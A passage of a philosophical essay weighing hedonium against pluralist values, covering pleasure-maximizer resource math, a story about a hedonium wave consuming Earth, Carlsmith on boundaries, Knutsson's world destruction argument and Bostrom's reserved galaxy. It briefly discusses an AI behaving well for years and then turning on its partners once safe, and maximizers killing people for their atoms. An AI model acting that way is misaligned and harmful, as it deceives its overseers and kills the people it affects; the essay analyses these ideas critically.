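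The result depends on how many resources a mind needs to exist at all. If we replace the 4 with any other fixed amount *F*, the best level of pleasure is the square root of *F*, so the less a mind needs, the less pleasure a maximizer should give it. Stuart Armstrong's argument that a truly happy mind must be more complex than a human one would make *F* large. If *F* were 100, the best universe would contain five minds at 10. But if a very simple mind were enough and *F* were only 0.01, the best universe would contain 50,000 minds at 0.1, which might barely notice their pleasure.

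These results require each extra unit of pleasure in a mind to take more resources than the last. If a mind at *w* took *w* + 4 units of resources, each extra unit of pleasure would take the same amount, and the fixed 4 would be spread over more pleasure, so more intense minds would always be more efficient. Total pleasure would be 200 with minds at 1, about 714 with minds at 10 and about 962 with minds at 100. The maximizer would then build the most blissful minds it could, as in the usual picture of hedonium.

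Trammell adds that the result depends on how much time the robots have. With unlimited time, they can keep moving on to new planets, where the first units of pleasure take few resources to produce. If time is limited, spreading further brings diminishing returns, because a planet they reach just before the end has little time to produce anything. They should then make the experiences on the planets they already have more intense. Suppose the robots in our illustration can set up only 50 minds before time runs out. They should use 20 units on each, which gives every mind a pleasure of 4. If they can set up only ten, they should use 100 on each, which gives every mind a pleasure of about 9.8. The total falls from 250 to 200 and then to 98, but the minds get closer to supreme bliss.

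So a long future doesn't by itself make mild contentment the best choice. Robots with plenty of places to build but little energy should make many mild experiences. If they have plenty of energy but nowhere else to build, they should make the existing experiences more intense.

### How much happier is a happier mind?

The case for mild pleasure also depends on the scale we use. Suppose we square every pleasure score, so that a mind at 2 counts as 4 and a mind at 10 counts as 100. The minds feel the same as before and take the same resources to build. But the 125 mild minds now total 500 and the 9.6 ecstatic ones total about 962, so the maximizer should build the ecstatic ones.

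Both scales rank the minds in the same order and disagree only about how much happier one is than another. Trammell's argument depends on how much, because the resources needed to make a mind happier can rise steeply on one scale and steadily on another. Knutsson's complaint about units therefore bears on what a pleasure maximizer should build. Until someone can say what makes one pleasure five times as great as another, even a person who knew every physical fact about the possible minds couldn't tell whether to build ecstatic ones or mildly contented ones.

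### A universe of contentment

If mild pleasure does produce the most pleasure overall, hedonists can no longer reply that hedonium would feel overwhelmingly wonderful. A mind at 2 out of 10 might feel like someone on the sofa on a pleasant afternoon. Carlsmith's description of the best possible pleasure as roaring with life and laughter wouldn't fit anyone in this universe.

*Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?* rejects the word "hedonium" because it sounds like a thing and not like something that matters. The essay instead uses "Welfareans" for the most valuable sentient beings possible, and ranks a universe filled with them far above one filled with humanoids. The change is fair, since people dismiss a substance more easily than somebody's joy. But the happiest possible beings may not make up the universe with the most happiness. In the table, the maximizer built minds at 2 when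 it could have built minds at 10. Anyone who preferred fewer, happier beings would have to give up the idea that only the total counts. That option is open to the essay, which doesn't commit itself to hedonistic utilitarianism.

Contentment may also be worth less than these numbers imply. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses the view that we act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs and desires. If that is right, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. Some followers of Epicurus similarly held that pleasure can't exceed the complete absence of pain. Someone could go further and argue that contentment is good only as relief from need. Filling a dead universe with contented minds would then add nothing of value. Hedonium would be worth no more than paperclips, but anyone who believed this would have no reason to build it.

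Trammell's argument does less to answer the complaint about sameness. Suppose we replace two minds at pleasure level 2 with one at level 1 and another at level 3. The total pleasure is still 4, but the resources needed rise from 16 to 18. Even varying how happy the minds are would therefore waste resources.

The calculation includes only how much pleasure the minds feel and the resources they use, not what they are happy about. If the pleasure of a warm bath and the pleasure of a good joke both took 8 units of resources for a mind at pleasure level 2, a maximizer could make some of each without losing any total pleasure. But thousands of different pleasures are unlikely to take exactly the same resources. If the bath took 1% less, the maximizer would make only baths. If identical experiences counted only once, it would vary the baths in whatever ways took the fewest extra resources.

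A pluralist who disliked the universe of supreme bliss would therefore have the same complaints about this one, even if nobody had died to make room for it. Its inhabitants might never meet a friend or discover anything, and they wouldn't have ecstasy to compensate.

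## The hedonium wave that reaches Earth: whether the fault lies in the takeover

Emma, who is six and a half, narrates a short story about the end of the world. A hedonium shockwave has already swallowed Betelgeuse and Alpha Centauri, and it will reach Earth in ten days. Emma thinks this means everyone will be happy forever, including her cat River. She expects to have candy for dinner every night and be a princess who trains Pokémon. She observes, "A lot of grownups are sad about being happy forever." Her father, a police officer, still goes to work, but the shops are empty and her mother keeps crying.

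The story never explains what the wave does to people, but the adults seem to know that it will use their bodies as raw material. The minds it makes will be blissful, but Emma's will not be one of them.

The adults' grief doesn't depend on what the wave builds. One reader assumed that the parents had invented the happiness to comfort their daughter, and that an asteroid or something similar was coming. The story works almost as well on that reading. It would also work if the wave were going to turn everyone's atoms into a civilization of artists, scientists and friends. So we may be horrified by the killing, in which case our horror is little evidence about hedonium.

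### Two complaints about paperclips

Carlsmith (2024) writes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that "utilitarians have paperclipper problems, too". Clippy is his nickname for the paperclip maximizer. He argues that a maximizer of anything has a reason to take people's atoms, because human bodies are very unlikely to be the best use of them.

Suppose 70 kilograms of matter produce 1 unit of pleasure as a person and 1,000 units as hedonium. A pleasure maximizer then loses 999 units for every person it spares. The same reasoning applies to "Fun", Yudkowsky's word for what would make a future worth living in. If those 70 kilograms could run a thousand simulated lives full of friendship and discovery, a maximizer of friendship and discovery would also kill the person, and a pluralist avoids this only by not maximizing.

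Carlsmith concludes that the usual fear of paperclip maximizers combines two complaints, that they would kill everyone and take what people own, and that they would waste the cosmos. We tend to conflate the two by saying that such a machine has the wrong values.

Carlsmith considers the waste without the killing by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they buy paperclips with their own money and stack them in their garages. He sees no reason for a liberal society to treat them differently from their neighbours who collect stamps or listen to noise music.

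Carlsmith then supposes that the sect becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, purely through hard work and honest trade. Its members still respect other people's rights and leave them ample room for their own pursuits, but they turn most of the universe's resources into paperclips. Carlsmith would still call this a catastrophic waste. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, whereas a machine that killed us for our atoms would be more like an invader.

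The difference affects what we may do to stop them. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you have to. But you may not run over five people because they are blocking the only road to the hospital, even if you will die without treatment. By the same reasoning, we would be permitted to do more to stop a machine that attacked us than to stop the sect, even if both would fill the same galaxies with paperclips.

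### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving other agents' wishes some weight for their own sake. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society he would want to change. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't just slaughter the aliens while escaping. Carlsmith thinks the aliens' wish not to die is already a reason not to kill them, whatever they do with their planet. He doesn't think satisfying wishes is all that matters, because on that theory the wishes of sadists would also count.

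Boundaries mark out each person's own business, such as their body, home and property. Carlsmith calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do inside their own boundaries. Many theories of what makes the world good are meddling because they apply to the whole world, including everyone's back garden. A classical utilitarian has to regret that Jim watches trashy television when he would enjoy Mozart more, and that neither Jim nor his television is hedonium.

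Boundaries don't protect everything that happens inside them. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and Carlsmith expects we will need similar rules for digital minds on home computers.

The sect is easier to accept if we replace its paperclips with hedonium. Suppose your neighbours spent their savings on small boxes of bliss. They would have to show that nothing in the boxes was suffering, but most people would then presumably leave them alone. Some might think the boxes a foolish way to spend money, but few would react as Emma's mother does.

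### How this changes the charge

On Carlsmith's account, a utilitarian maximizer resembles a paperclip maximizer in how it treats others. What the two make is a separate matter, and he says we like "happier onium" than Clippy does. The original charge was that a universe of bliss is about as bad as a universe of paperclips because both lack what we value. The killing can't support that claim, because a wave of Fun would kill just as many people and nobody would conclude that friendship and discovery are worthless.

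The people in the way would therefore suffer the same wrong from all three waves, but the universes left behind would be very different. If that wrong is what horrifies us, we can condemn the hedonium wave as strongly as the paperclip wave and still think its result is much better.

The killing also barely reduces the total value. On the earlier estimate of 10^25 minds per star, the eight billion people on Earth are less than one part in 10^15 of what one star could hold. So someone who thinks the killing is the worst thing about the wave must believe it is wrong in a way that adding up value doesn't capture.

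### Wanting the bliss without the wave

Some of the story's readers took this position. One found it intuitive that a universe of the best possible experience would be clearly better than quadrillions of people living wonderful but separate lives. But this reader thought it wrong to convert anyone by force, because people own their bodies and nobody may decide how to use someone else's property, even if they would use it better.

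Another reader asked why property should matter so much. Perhaps we respect it only because doing so usually makes people better off, in which case someone who could produce well-being directly wouldn't need the rule. This reader added that evolution made us, without our consent, want to survive and have children even when our lives are full of suffering. On this view, we have no free choice for the wave to override, and can only exchange the programming nature forced on us for better programming.

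If our wish to live doesn't count because evolution gave it to us without our agreement, then neither does our wish to be happy, since evolution also made us like pleasure and dislike pain. The wave would then have no purpose. And a person who wants to live loses something she wants if the wave kills her, wherever that wish came from.

Emma can't wait for the wave to arrive, but her enthusiasm is not consent, because she thinks she will survive it and still have her cat and a closet full of dresses.

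One reader who welcomed the wave had made a similar mistake, assuming that it would make existing people happy. After learning that it would probably tear them apart, the reader found it more bittersweet but still preferred it, because there is so much intense suffering on Earth. Even so, the reader thought nobody should ever start such a wave, because nobody could be sure it would produce bliss rather than agony.

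### Which theories imply replacing everyone

Philosophers often reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to imply that we should painlessly kill everyone to prevent future suffering. Many of them prefer traditional utilitarianism, but Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem.

His version of traditional utilitarianism says that an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as much well-being, minus negative well-being, as any other available act. He tests it with two cases:

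- In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everybody and replace us with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that the total becomes greater.
- In Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers any more, but someone can kill everybody and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total.

Under the theory, killing everyone would be right in both cases, even for a very small gain. The paradise is the more useful case because it contains no suffering, so the killer can appeal only to the extra happiness. A hedonium wave that reached the real Earth would also end a great deal of suffering.

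Knutsson expects much the same result for prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the well-being of the worse off. He also describes a pluralist who thinks we should maximize both well-being and beauty, and who regards courage as a virtue. If the pluralist could courageously replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, this pluralist's theory would seem to require it. So adding more goods doesn't solve the problem, as Carlsmith's remark about Fun also suggests.

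One could avoid it by denying that creating happy beings is good at all, but that would also remove any reason to build hedonium.

Knutsson aims to defend negative utilitarianism, and he thinks killing to reduce suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. We put down badly injured animals, and a police officer may shoot someone who is about to kill others. Creating extremely happy beings doesn't seem to justify killing in the same way. One can accept this without being a negative utilitarian, because the claim is about what can justify killing and doesn't imply that happiness is worthless.

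### Doubt, cooperation and rules

Utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. The strongest reason is that an AI designed to fill the universe with happiness might fill it with suffering instead. Knutsson therefore thinks a careful and peaceful approach may well be best from a utilitarian point of view.

Our galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars, so a project to convert the whole galaxy would lose only about one part in a hundred billion by sparing our solar system. If attacking Earth raised the chance of losing the entire project by more than that, a utilitarian should leave us alone.

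Cooperation gives another reason. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked utilitarians whether they accepted Suboptimal Earth. Carl Shulman, who isn't a utilitarian, wrote in the discussion that followed that utilitarians should want to bind themselves not to harm people with other moral views, because both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. If everyone knew that utilitarians would kill them at the first opportunity, nobody would let utilitarians near anything powerful.

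Knutsson asked about a dictator so strong that he could ignore everyone else on Earth. Shulman answered that even this dictator might be living in a simulation built to test him, or might one day meet aliens who cared how he had behaved. But he conceded that one could rule out such possibilities in the thought experiment, and that the dictator would then commit atrocities. Shulman thought this gave everyone else a reason to keep such people from gaining power.

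An AI might have less need of allies than any dictator. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes pointed out that a human who wants help has to be charming or share the spoils, whereas an AI could make more copies of itself. It might also behave well for years and turn on its partners as soon as it was safe, which few humans have the patience to do. As a remedy, Shulman suggested that two AIs that didn't trust each other could openly build a third to carry out their agreement, and hand over their resources to it a little at a time. But that helps only if each has something the other needs.

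Utilitarians also say that people usually get better results by following rules, such as a rule against killing, than by calculating what would be best each time. On this view, a good person would have a character that made killing everyone unthinkable. Knutsson gives three reasons why this doesn't answer the objection. The killing could still be the right act according to the theory, even if a good person would never do it. The best character might also differ for a president or dictator, who is more likely to face such a choice. And if utilitarians should ever stop and calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high.

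Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, thinks utilitarianism already includes the tolerance that Carlsmith wants. People value being free to do as they like at home, so a utilitarian who counts everything people value will count that too. This argument works only if utility means getting what one wants, since a hedonist can reply that nobody feels worse after a painless death. Even if wishes count, the wave could create far more minds that wanted to exist than there are people who want it to stop. To protect us, Dearnaley would have to give less weight to the wishes of minds that don't exist yet.

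### Accepting the implication

Other utilitarians accept that it would be right to replace us. One participant in the 2019 discussion argued that only experience matters, not personal identity. If someone vaporized you in your sleep and a perfect copy of you appeared a millisecond later, it is hard to say what would be bad about that. And if replacing you with a copy isn't bad, perhaps replacing you with somebody happier is good. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has praised making way for better beings, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. But Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind.

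The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* defends replacement against a principle of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Richard Chappell has called this principle the best objection to utilitarianism he has met. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, describes the intuition behind it, which is that we should sometimes preserve a valuable thing even though we could replace it with something as good or better. For example, most parents wouldn't exchange their child for a slightly happier one.

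The blogger blames this on status quo bias, and then offers the conservative a dilemma. Replacement may be bad only when it happens, subtracting a fixed amount of value. If it subtracts 1,000 units, you should still exchange your child for one who would be 1,500 units happier. Or it may stay bad for as long as the original would have lasted. Imagine someone who is barely happy but would live forever. After a century a slightly happier person replaces him, then a still happier one, and so on until everyone is blissful. On this version of conservatism, each step makes the world worse, so the blissful world at the end is worse than the dreary one at the start.

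One reader replied that conservatives can accept the fee, since they object only to replacing things for small gains. That is a sensible answer about children, but it leaves conservatives with no objection to the hedonium wave, because if the total is what counts, nothing could offer a larger gain than hedonium.

Status quo bias explains why we keep old paintings better than it explains why we object to the wave. Cohen's principle covers anything valuable, including paintings, which have no preference about being replaced. Even if we gave up the principle entirely, we would still have Carlsmith's reason not to kill the people on Earth, which is that they don't want to die.

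### When force is certain to succeed

Suppose now that the wave is certain to produce real bliss, and that nobody can resist it or punish whoever sent it. Then neither doubt about its success nor the hope of trade gives a utilitarian a reason to hold back. Rules of thumb don't either, because we follow them to avoid mistakes, and by utilitarian standards sending this wave isn't a mistake.

One practical reason against the takeover might remain. Some decision theorists think that your choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If so, someone who killed everyone on Earth for the sake of her values should expect more agents on distant worlds to do the same for theirs, and she might dislike the results. Knutsson mentions this argument, and it could apply even if she were certain to succeed here. But it depends on a disputed theory and requires enough agents like her.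 If she also knew that going ahead would raise the total value across all worlds, then according to the theory she should do it.

A utilitarian could object that nobody will ever be certain of so much. This is probably true, and it is a good reason not to fear most utilitarians. But if the wave would be wrong even when it was sure to work, the risk of failure can't be the whole reason it is wrong.

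The reader who wanted the bliss but wouldn't take people's bodies has an answer that does cover this case. Hedonism doesn't settle what we may do to bring about good outcomes. Someone can believe that a universe of hedonium would be the best possible outcome and that nobody may kill for it, just as one can believe that a stranger would make better use of your kidney and that nobody may take it. She has to give up the part of Knutsson's definition that makes an act right whenever it has the best result.

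She would also need her rule against killing to be very strong. Many philosophers who accept such rules think we may break them when enough is at stake, and Carlsmith points out that they still face the same problem. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only if doing so gains more than a million lives. Killing eight billion people would then require a gain of more than 8 × 10^15 lives, and one star full of blissful minds would provide over a billion times that many.

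She could make the rule absolute, but most people would find that hard to accept if killing one person were the only way to save everyone else. A better answer, drawing on Knutsson's point about killing to create happiness, is that perhaps only preventing terrible harm can justify breaking the rule. The absence of new happy minds harms nobody, so the number of minds the wave would create makes no difference. The rule would clearly forbid the wave in Suboptimal Paradise, though perhaps not on an Earth where the wave would end enough suffering.

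None of this explains what is wrong with hedonium if nobody dies for it unwillingly. In the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai imagined that nearly all humans had become utilitarians and colonized the universe, and someone then found a way to replace them with happier beings. If they all agreed to be replaced, there would be no takeover. Another participant, Michael St Jules, found this much less repugnant, and thought overruling everyone involved would be worse than accepting their choice.

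Carlsmith doesn't think respecting boundaries is enough for a good future, since love, joy and even consciousness could disappear without anyone breaking a law. Hedonium would at least preserve joy, but one of the story's readers thought a perfectly engineered hedonium universe would be undesirable even if nobody had to be killed to make it. The reader objects to the waste, so a utilitarian can't answer the objection by promising to leave Earth alone.

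## One galaxy kept back: what each side loses in the other's best future

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses building a machine that works out what is morally right and then does it. The machine might conclude that classical utilitarianism is true and turn everything it could reach into hedonium, which would probably kill us all. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests letting the machine use every galaxy except the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still become hedonium, and humans and other animals could build civilizations in ours for billions of years.

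A classical utilitarian would lose about one part in a hundred billion, the same fraction that someone with $100 billion would lose by dropping a dollar. Forethought estimates that only 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which would make the fraction five times larger but still tiny.

### A tiny fraction of an enormous number

Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer the reserve, and that this preference is compatible with giving morality great weight. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that it is compatible. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so he thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to it, just as the survival of seven billion other people doesn't excuse a murder. If the reserve held 10^24 thriving beings and hedonium would have put 10^45 even happier ones in the same space, each inhabitant would exist in place of 10^21 others.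 Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but he doesn't think a classical utilitarian could call choosing it a small moral lapse.

On an additive theory he is right. A galaxy of bliss adds the same amount of value however many other galaxies are already blissful, so a utilitarian who fully controlled the machine would have no reason to spare one. The fraction matters when she might not get everything, because sparing one galaxy, like sparing Earth, could then be worthwhile for a very small gain in safety.

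The fraction may also matter if she isn't sure her theory is true. Suppose she is 99.9% confident in classical utilitarianism and gives the other 0.1% to a theory on which one galaxy of human civilization is nearly as good as any future could be. If each theory scores a dead universe at 0 and its own best future at 100, the reserve on average loses her about a billionth of a point and gains her about a tenth.

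But this result comes mostly from putting both theories on the same scale of 0 to 100, and Forethought points out that this has a strange consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The best future for a utilitarian became over a billion times larger too, but it still scores 100, so each blissful galaxy now counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. It seems absurd that a discovery about distant galaxies should make a moral theory matter so much less in decisions about our own. Forethought thinks more plausible ways of comparing theories give extra weight to those with no upper limit on value, and these methods could favour taking the last galaxy.

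In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the same kind of uncertainty. They accept that some ways of handling it would give everything to the minds that benefit most from resources, but they find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better not to.

### What one galaxy is worth to a pluralist

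For a pluralist, the value of the reserve depends on how quickly additional resources stop adding value. The table assumes that there are a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and that the hedonium outside the reserve has no value.

| How value grows with resources | Share of the best future that one galaxy provides |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | One hundred-billionth |
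| With the square root of resources | About three millionths |
| With the logarithm of the number of stars | One half |
| Up to a limit, half reached with a hundredth of a galaxy | 99% |
| Up to a limit, half reached with a thousand galaxies | 0.1% |

In the last two rows, *n* galaxies provide *n*/(*n* + *k*) of the greatest possible value, where *k* is the number of galaxies needed to provide half of it. So an upper limit on value doesn't make the reserve satisfying unless one galaxy provides most of that value.

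A pluralist in the first row loses nearly everything, and the reserve makes up for very little of that loss. She should care much more about the other galaxies. If a galaxy of hedonium is worth even 1% as much to her as a galaxy of rich civilization, the hedonium provides a billion times as much value as the reserve. Given the choice, she should give up the Milky Way for hedonium that is very slightly better by her standards.

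A pluralist in the fourth row loses only 1%, and she would lose the same 1% if the other galaxies became paperclips. For her, hedonium in distant galaxies is about as bad as paperclips there, but only because neither is very bad. She would still lose a great deal if nobody kept a galaxy back.

At this scale, the charge against hedonium therefore depends on whether human values are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good a future can be by those values, and on how soon we would approach that limit.

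### Fussy and easygoing values

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary human values are close to the fourth row. They compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than we do from the same resources. Giving humans 0.01% and the super-beneficiaries the rest is about 99.99% as good for a total utilitarian as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be at least 90% as good by ordinary human values as keeping everything for humans, since 0.01% would still make us far richer than we are today. Under Bostrom's reserve, the utilitarian would give up much less than 0.01%.

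They offer the 90% as a judgment, and one way to test it is with a gamble. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in our solar system, where a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, without war or unnecessary suffering. Would you exchange it for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the universe, with extinction otherwise? If value grows in proportion to resources, you should accept, because the universe has far more than 100,000 times the resources of our solar system.

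Most people would presumably refuse the gamble. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that their values are bounded. Someone could think the gamble has the better expected outcome and still believe that nobody may take such a risk with other people's lives. A utilitarian could also answer that we refuse because we can't grasp how much larger the universe is.

Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best one by its standards. It calls a view "fussy" if futures at least half as good as the best feasible one are very unlikely, say below 1%, unless people make more serious efforts than they do today to bring about the best outcome. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy because a good future has to use almost every galaxy. It probably also has to use them in nearly the best way, because the best uses of matter may produce far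 more value than almost all others. The best use might be a planet with a history lasting an epoch, or a simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

Forethought argues that most bounded views aren't easygoing. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe may be infinite, and even if it is only very large, it probably contains a great many alien civilizations. Nothing humanity did would then change the total by much. A curve that flattens out is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the value we add would again grow nearly in proportion to the number of galaxies we have. A pluralist with this view is therefore back in the first row of the table.

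To be satisfied with one galaxy, she has to apply the limit to the difference humanity makes, whatever aliens are doing. This is awkward in its own way, because she could then prefer one option even though another gave a better chance of reaching any given level of total value.

She must also decide how to combine good things with bad ones. If she applies a limit to each separately, a very small amount of suffering can ruin the future. Suppose a utopia around one star gets her halfway to the limit on good things, and the same amount of suffering gets her halfway to an equal limit on bad things. Then suffering around one star out of 10^22 subtracts, by her count, half of all the value there could be. The reserve would satisfy her only if the people making hedonium elsewhere never accidentally filled even one star system with pain.

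Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes her more easygoing, but tiny changes can then have enormous effects. If enough good galaxies exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one utopia around one star would make it a mostly great future. Counting pleasure among the good things would also create a problem for her case against hedonium, because a hundred billion blissful galaxies would reach the limit by themselves and the reserved galaxy would add almost nothing.

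She could avoid that by setting separate limits for pleasure, friendship and discovery. Hedonium would then supply nearly all the pleasure she could want, and the reserve could supply most of the friendship and discovery. On this version of pluralism, Bostrom's compromise would be close to the best future possible.

Forethought concludes that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct. Its argument is a good reason not to assume that bounded values are simple, but the charge against hedonium is about the values people actually have, which may not be consistent enough to fit any of these formulas. If someone would be content with one galaxy, showing that her preference is hard to state precisely doesn't make her desperate for the other hundred billion.

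### The charge reversed

A classical utilitarian can bring the same charge against everyone else. Suppose that hedonium yields a million times as much pleasure per unit of energy as rich human lives do, and that humanity fills every reachable galaxy with art, friendship and discovery. On a utilitarian scale where paperclips score 0 and hedonium scores 100, this future scores 0.0001.

The utilitarian would get as much value from 100,000 galaxies of hedonium as from utopia, even if the other 99.9999% of the universe were paperclips. She should also prefer a two-in-a-million chance of hedonium, with paperclips otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia. If "about as bad" refers to the fraction of possible value lost, her numbers imply that a universe of happy civilizations is about as bad as one of paperclips, which most people would find bizarre.

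Nobody knows whether the ratio is a million. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which digital minds could get more well-being from resources than biological humans do. In one of their examples, the energy that supports a person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 times as much life. But that advantage would disappear if the humanists became digital too. Running minds faster doesn't obviously raise the ratio either, since a mind that thinks twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware.

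Hedonium's remaining advantages come from what it leaves out and how good it feels. It could do without detailed vision, for example, which occupies much of the human cortex, since blind people seem no less conscious than anyone else. Engineers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that weaken our pleasures, and might create kinds of bliss that no human brain can produce.

Forethought quotes Dostoevsky's remark that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures. If we take him literally and allow five seconds, that bliss was worth more than 60 million times as much as ordinary life. Forethought doubts that he would really have made the trade. It also cites a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This somewhat supports the idea that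 the best experiences are far above the rest, but a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a million.

A smaller ratio would make the reversed charge much weaker. If hedonium were only ten times as efficient, the humanist utopia would score 10 out of 100. At the earlier figures of 7 units against 10, it would score 70. The humanists could also narrow the gap by making their own lives more blissful, as Pearce recommends.

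### Why both sides say the same thing

This symmetry follows from the general version of the fragility thesis, which is that agents with slightly different values will find little worth in each other's optimized futures. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why we don't notice the problem now. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better hospitals, because health helps with almost everything. As technology improves, they will run out of shared goals like this. The one who values only pleasure may then want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, which would leave fewer and fewer preferences to satisfy. *Convergence and Compromise* compares the two to walkers who are close together after ten metres because they started from the same spot, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

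The symmetry weakens the comparison with paperclips, though it doesn't tell us which future is best. A pluralist can still say that the utilitarian has the wrong values, and the utilitarian can say the same about her. But if nearly every future except one's own favourite is "about as bad as paperclips", we learn very little about hedonium in particular when someone describes it that way. Two pluralists who gave different weights to friendship and discovery might say the same about each other's favourite futures.

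The phrase also hides how good the losing future could be. Before the 1920s, someone who believed that the Milky Way was the whole universe would have scored a wonderful civilization spanning it at nearly 100. After learning about the other galaxies, they would have to score it close to 0 if value grows in proportion to resources. Nobody in that civilization would be worse off, but the score would fall because we could have done so much more elsewhere.

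The utilitarian can admit that the humanist utopia has value by her own standard, because it contains an immense amount of pleasure. A pluralist who gives pleasure some independent value should likewise admit that hedonium has value. But a pluralist who holds the strict conjunctive view sees no value in hedonium. She can still claim that it would be as bad as paperclips, though the fragility of value alone wouldn't justify that claim.

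### Trading galaxies

If each side would lose so much in the other's best future, both have a reason to bargain. Forethought doubts that most people will come to agree about ethics, even with superintelligent advisers, because people who start from different values and reflect in different ways can reach different views without making any factual mistakes. It thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to be motivated by what is best and to trade with everyone else. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, if we survive, below 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the essay led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

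Trade could produce a reserve like Bostrom's. Suppose a utilitarian and an easygoing pluralist each control 50 billion galaxies. A hundredth of a galaxy gets the pluralist halfway to the limit of what she wants, and ten galaxies get her 99.9% of the way, so she could keep ten and give the utilitarian the rest. The utilitarian's share would rise from half of the galaxies to nearly all of them. In return, the utilitarian could promise to help defend the ten galaxies and to take great care not to create suffering in the others. Haggstrom's objection has much less force here, because the utilitarian would forgo bliss in ten galaxies to get far more than she could otherwise have had, not out of sentiment.

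Two people who both value each extra galaxy as much as the last have less to gain from exchanging galaxies. If they split the universe equally, each gets half of what she wanted, which is no better on average than tossing a coin for all of it. But splitting avoids a fight, and Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents competing for power may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. If a war would destroy a fifth of the galaxies and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% of the original galaxies from fighting, compared with 50% from splitting them.

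They could do better still by finding something they both like. Perhaps engineers could give blissful minds real friends and discoveries while keeping 80% of the pleasure. If the pluralist thought such minds were 80% as good as her ideal, filling the universe with them would give each side 80% of what it wants. But if adding friendship used up nearly all the computing power, as the million-to-one ratio suggests it might, the utilitarian would do better to fill her own half with pure bliss.

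Bargaining also makes blackmail possible. In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could cancel the gains from trade or even leave things worse than before. A group that cared nothing about pain could threaten to fill its galaxies with dolorium unless the utilitarian made concessions. If it sometimes carried out the threat, the suffering could outweigh a great deal of bliss. A pluralist who thinks pain around a single star can destroy half the value of the future would be even easier to blackmail.

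The reserve would also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both humans and digital minds do well than to stop either from trampling the other later. Once the new minds vastly outnumbered us, we might have nothing to offer them in exchange for our galaxy. One possible solution is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with protecting groups that are expensive to support, including elderly people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent to such an agreement. Many of us would object to parents who engineered their children's preferences that precisely, even to preserve a good arrangement.

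### Is a paperclip universe worth nothing?

All of these scores put paperclips at 0. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) likewise counts takeover by an AI with the wrong goals among futures of roughly zero value. Zero may be too low if conscious beings make the paperclips. Members of a paperclip-making civilization might enjoy their work, just as a stamp collector can take great pleasure in finding a stamp, even though neither object has value of its own. Even if they felt no pleasure, they might have preferences about paperclips, and on the desire theory of welfare, getting what they want could be good for them.

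A utilitarian who cares about pleasure would have to count any that the paperclip makers felt. Suppose they used a thousandth of the universe's energy and got as much pleasure from it as rich human lives would. The paperclip universe would then be worth a thousandth of the humanist utopia and, at the million-to-one ratio, a billionth of hedonium. That fraction is very close to 0, though the absolute amount of pleasure could still be vast.

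The makers might not exist for long. A true maximizer would use unconscious machinery if that produced more paperclips, and would eventually melt down its workers. The future might be worth much more than 0 if the AI had instead picked up some ideas about what is worthwhile from human writing and pursued an odd goal less single-mindedly. But that future would no longer be a good example of the universe people have in mind when they compare hedonium to paperclips.

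LessWrong user DataPacRat asked about the benchmark directly in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* In the scenario, all other life is about to die, and you can choose whether an intelligent paperclip maximizer survives. Some participants would save the machine. One thought paperclips would be a sort of memorial to humanity, since humans invented them, but would choose some form of life between trilobites and early human relatives over the machine. Another argued that we should give some weight to several theories of value, and that the machine does fairly well on those that count satisfied desires or scientific achievement.

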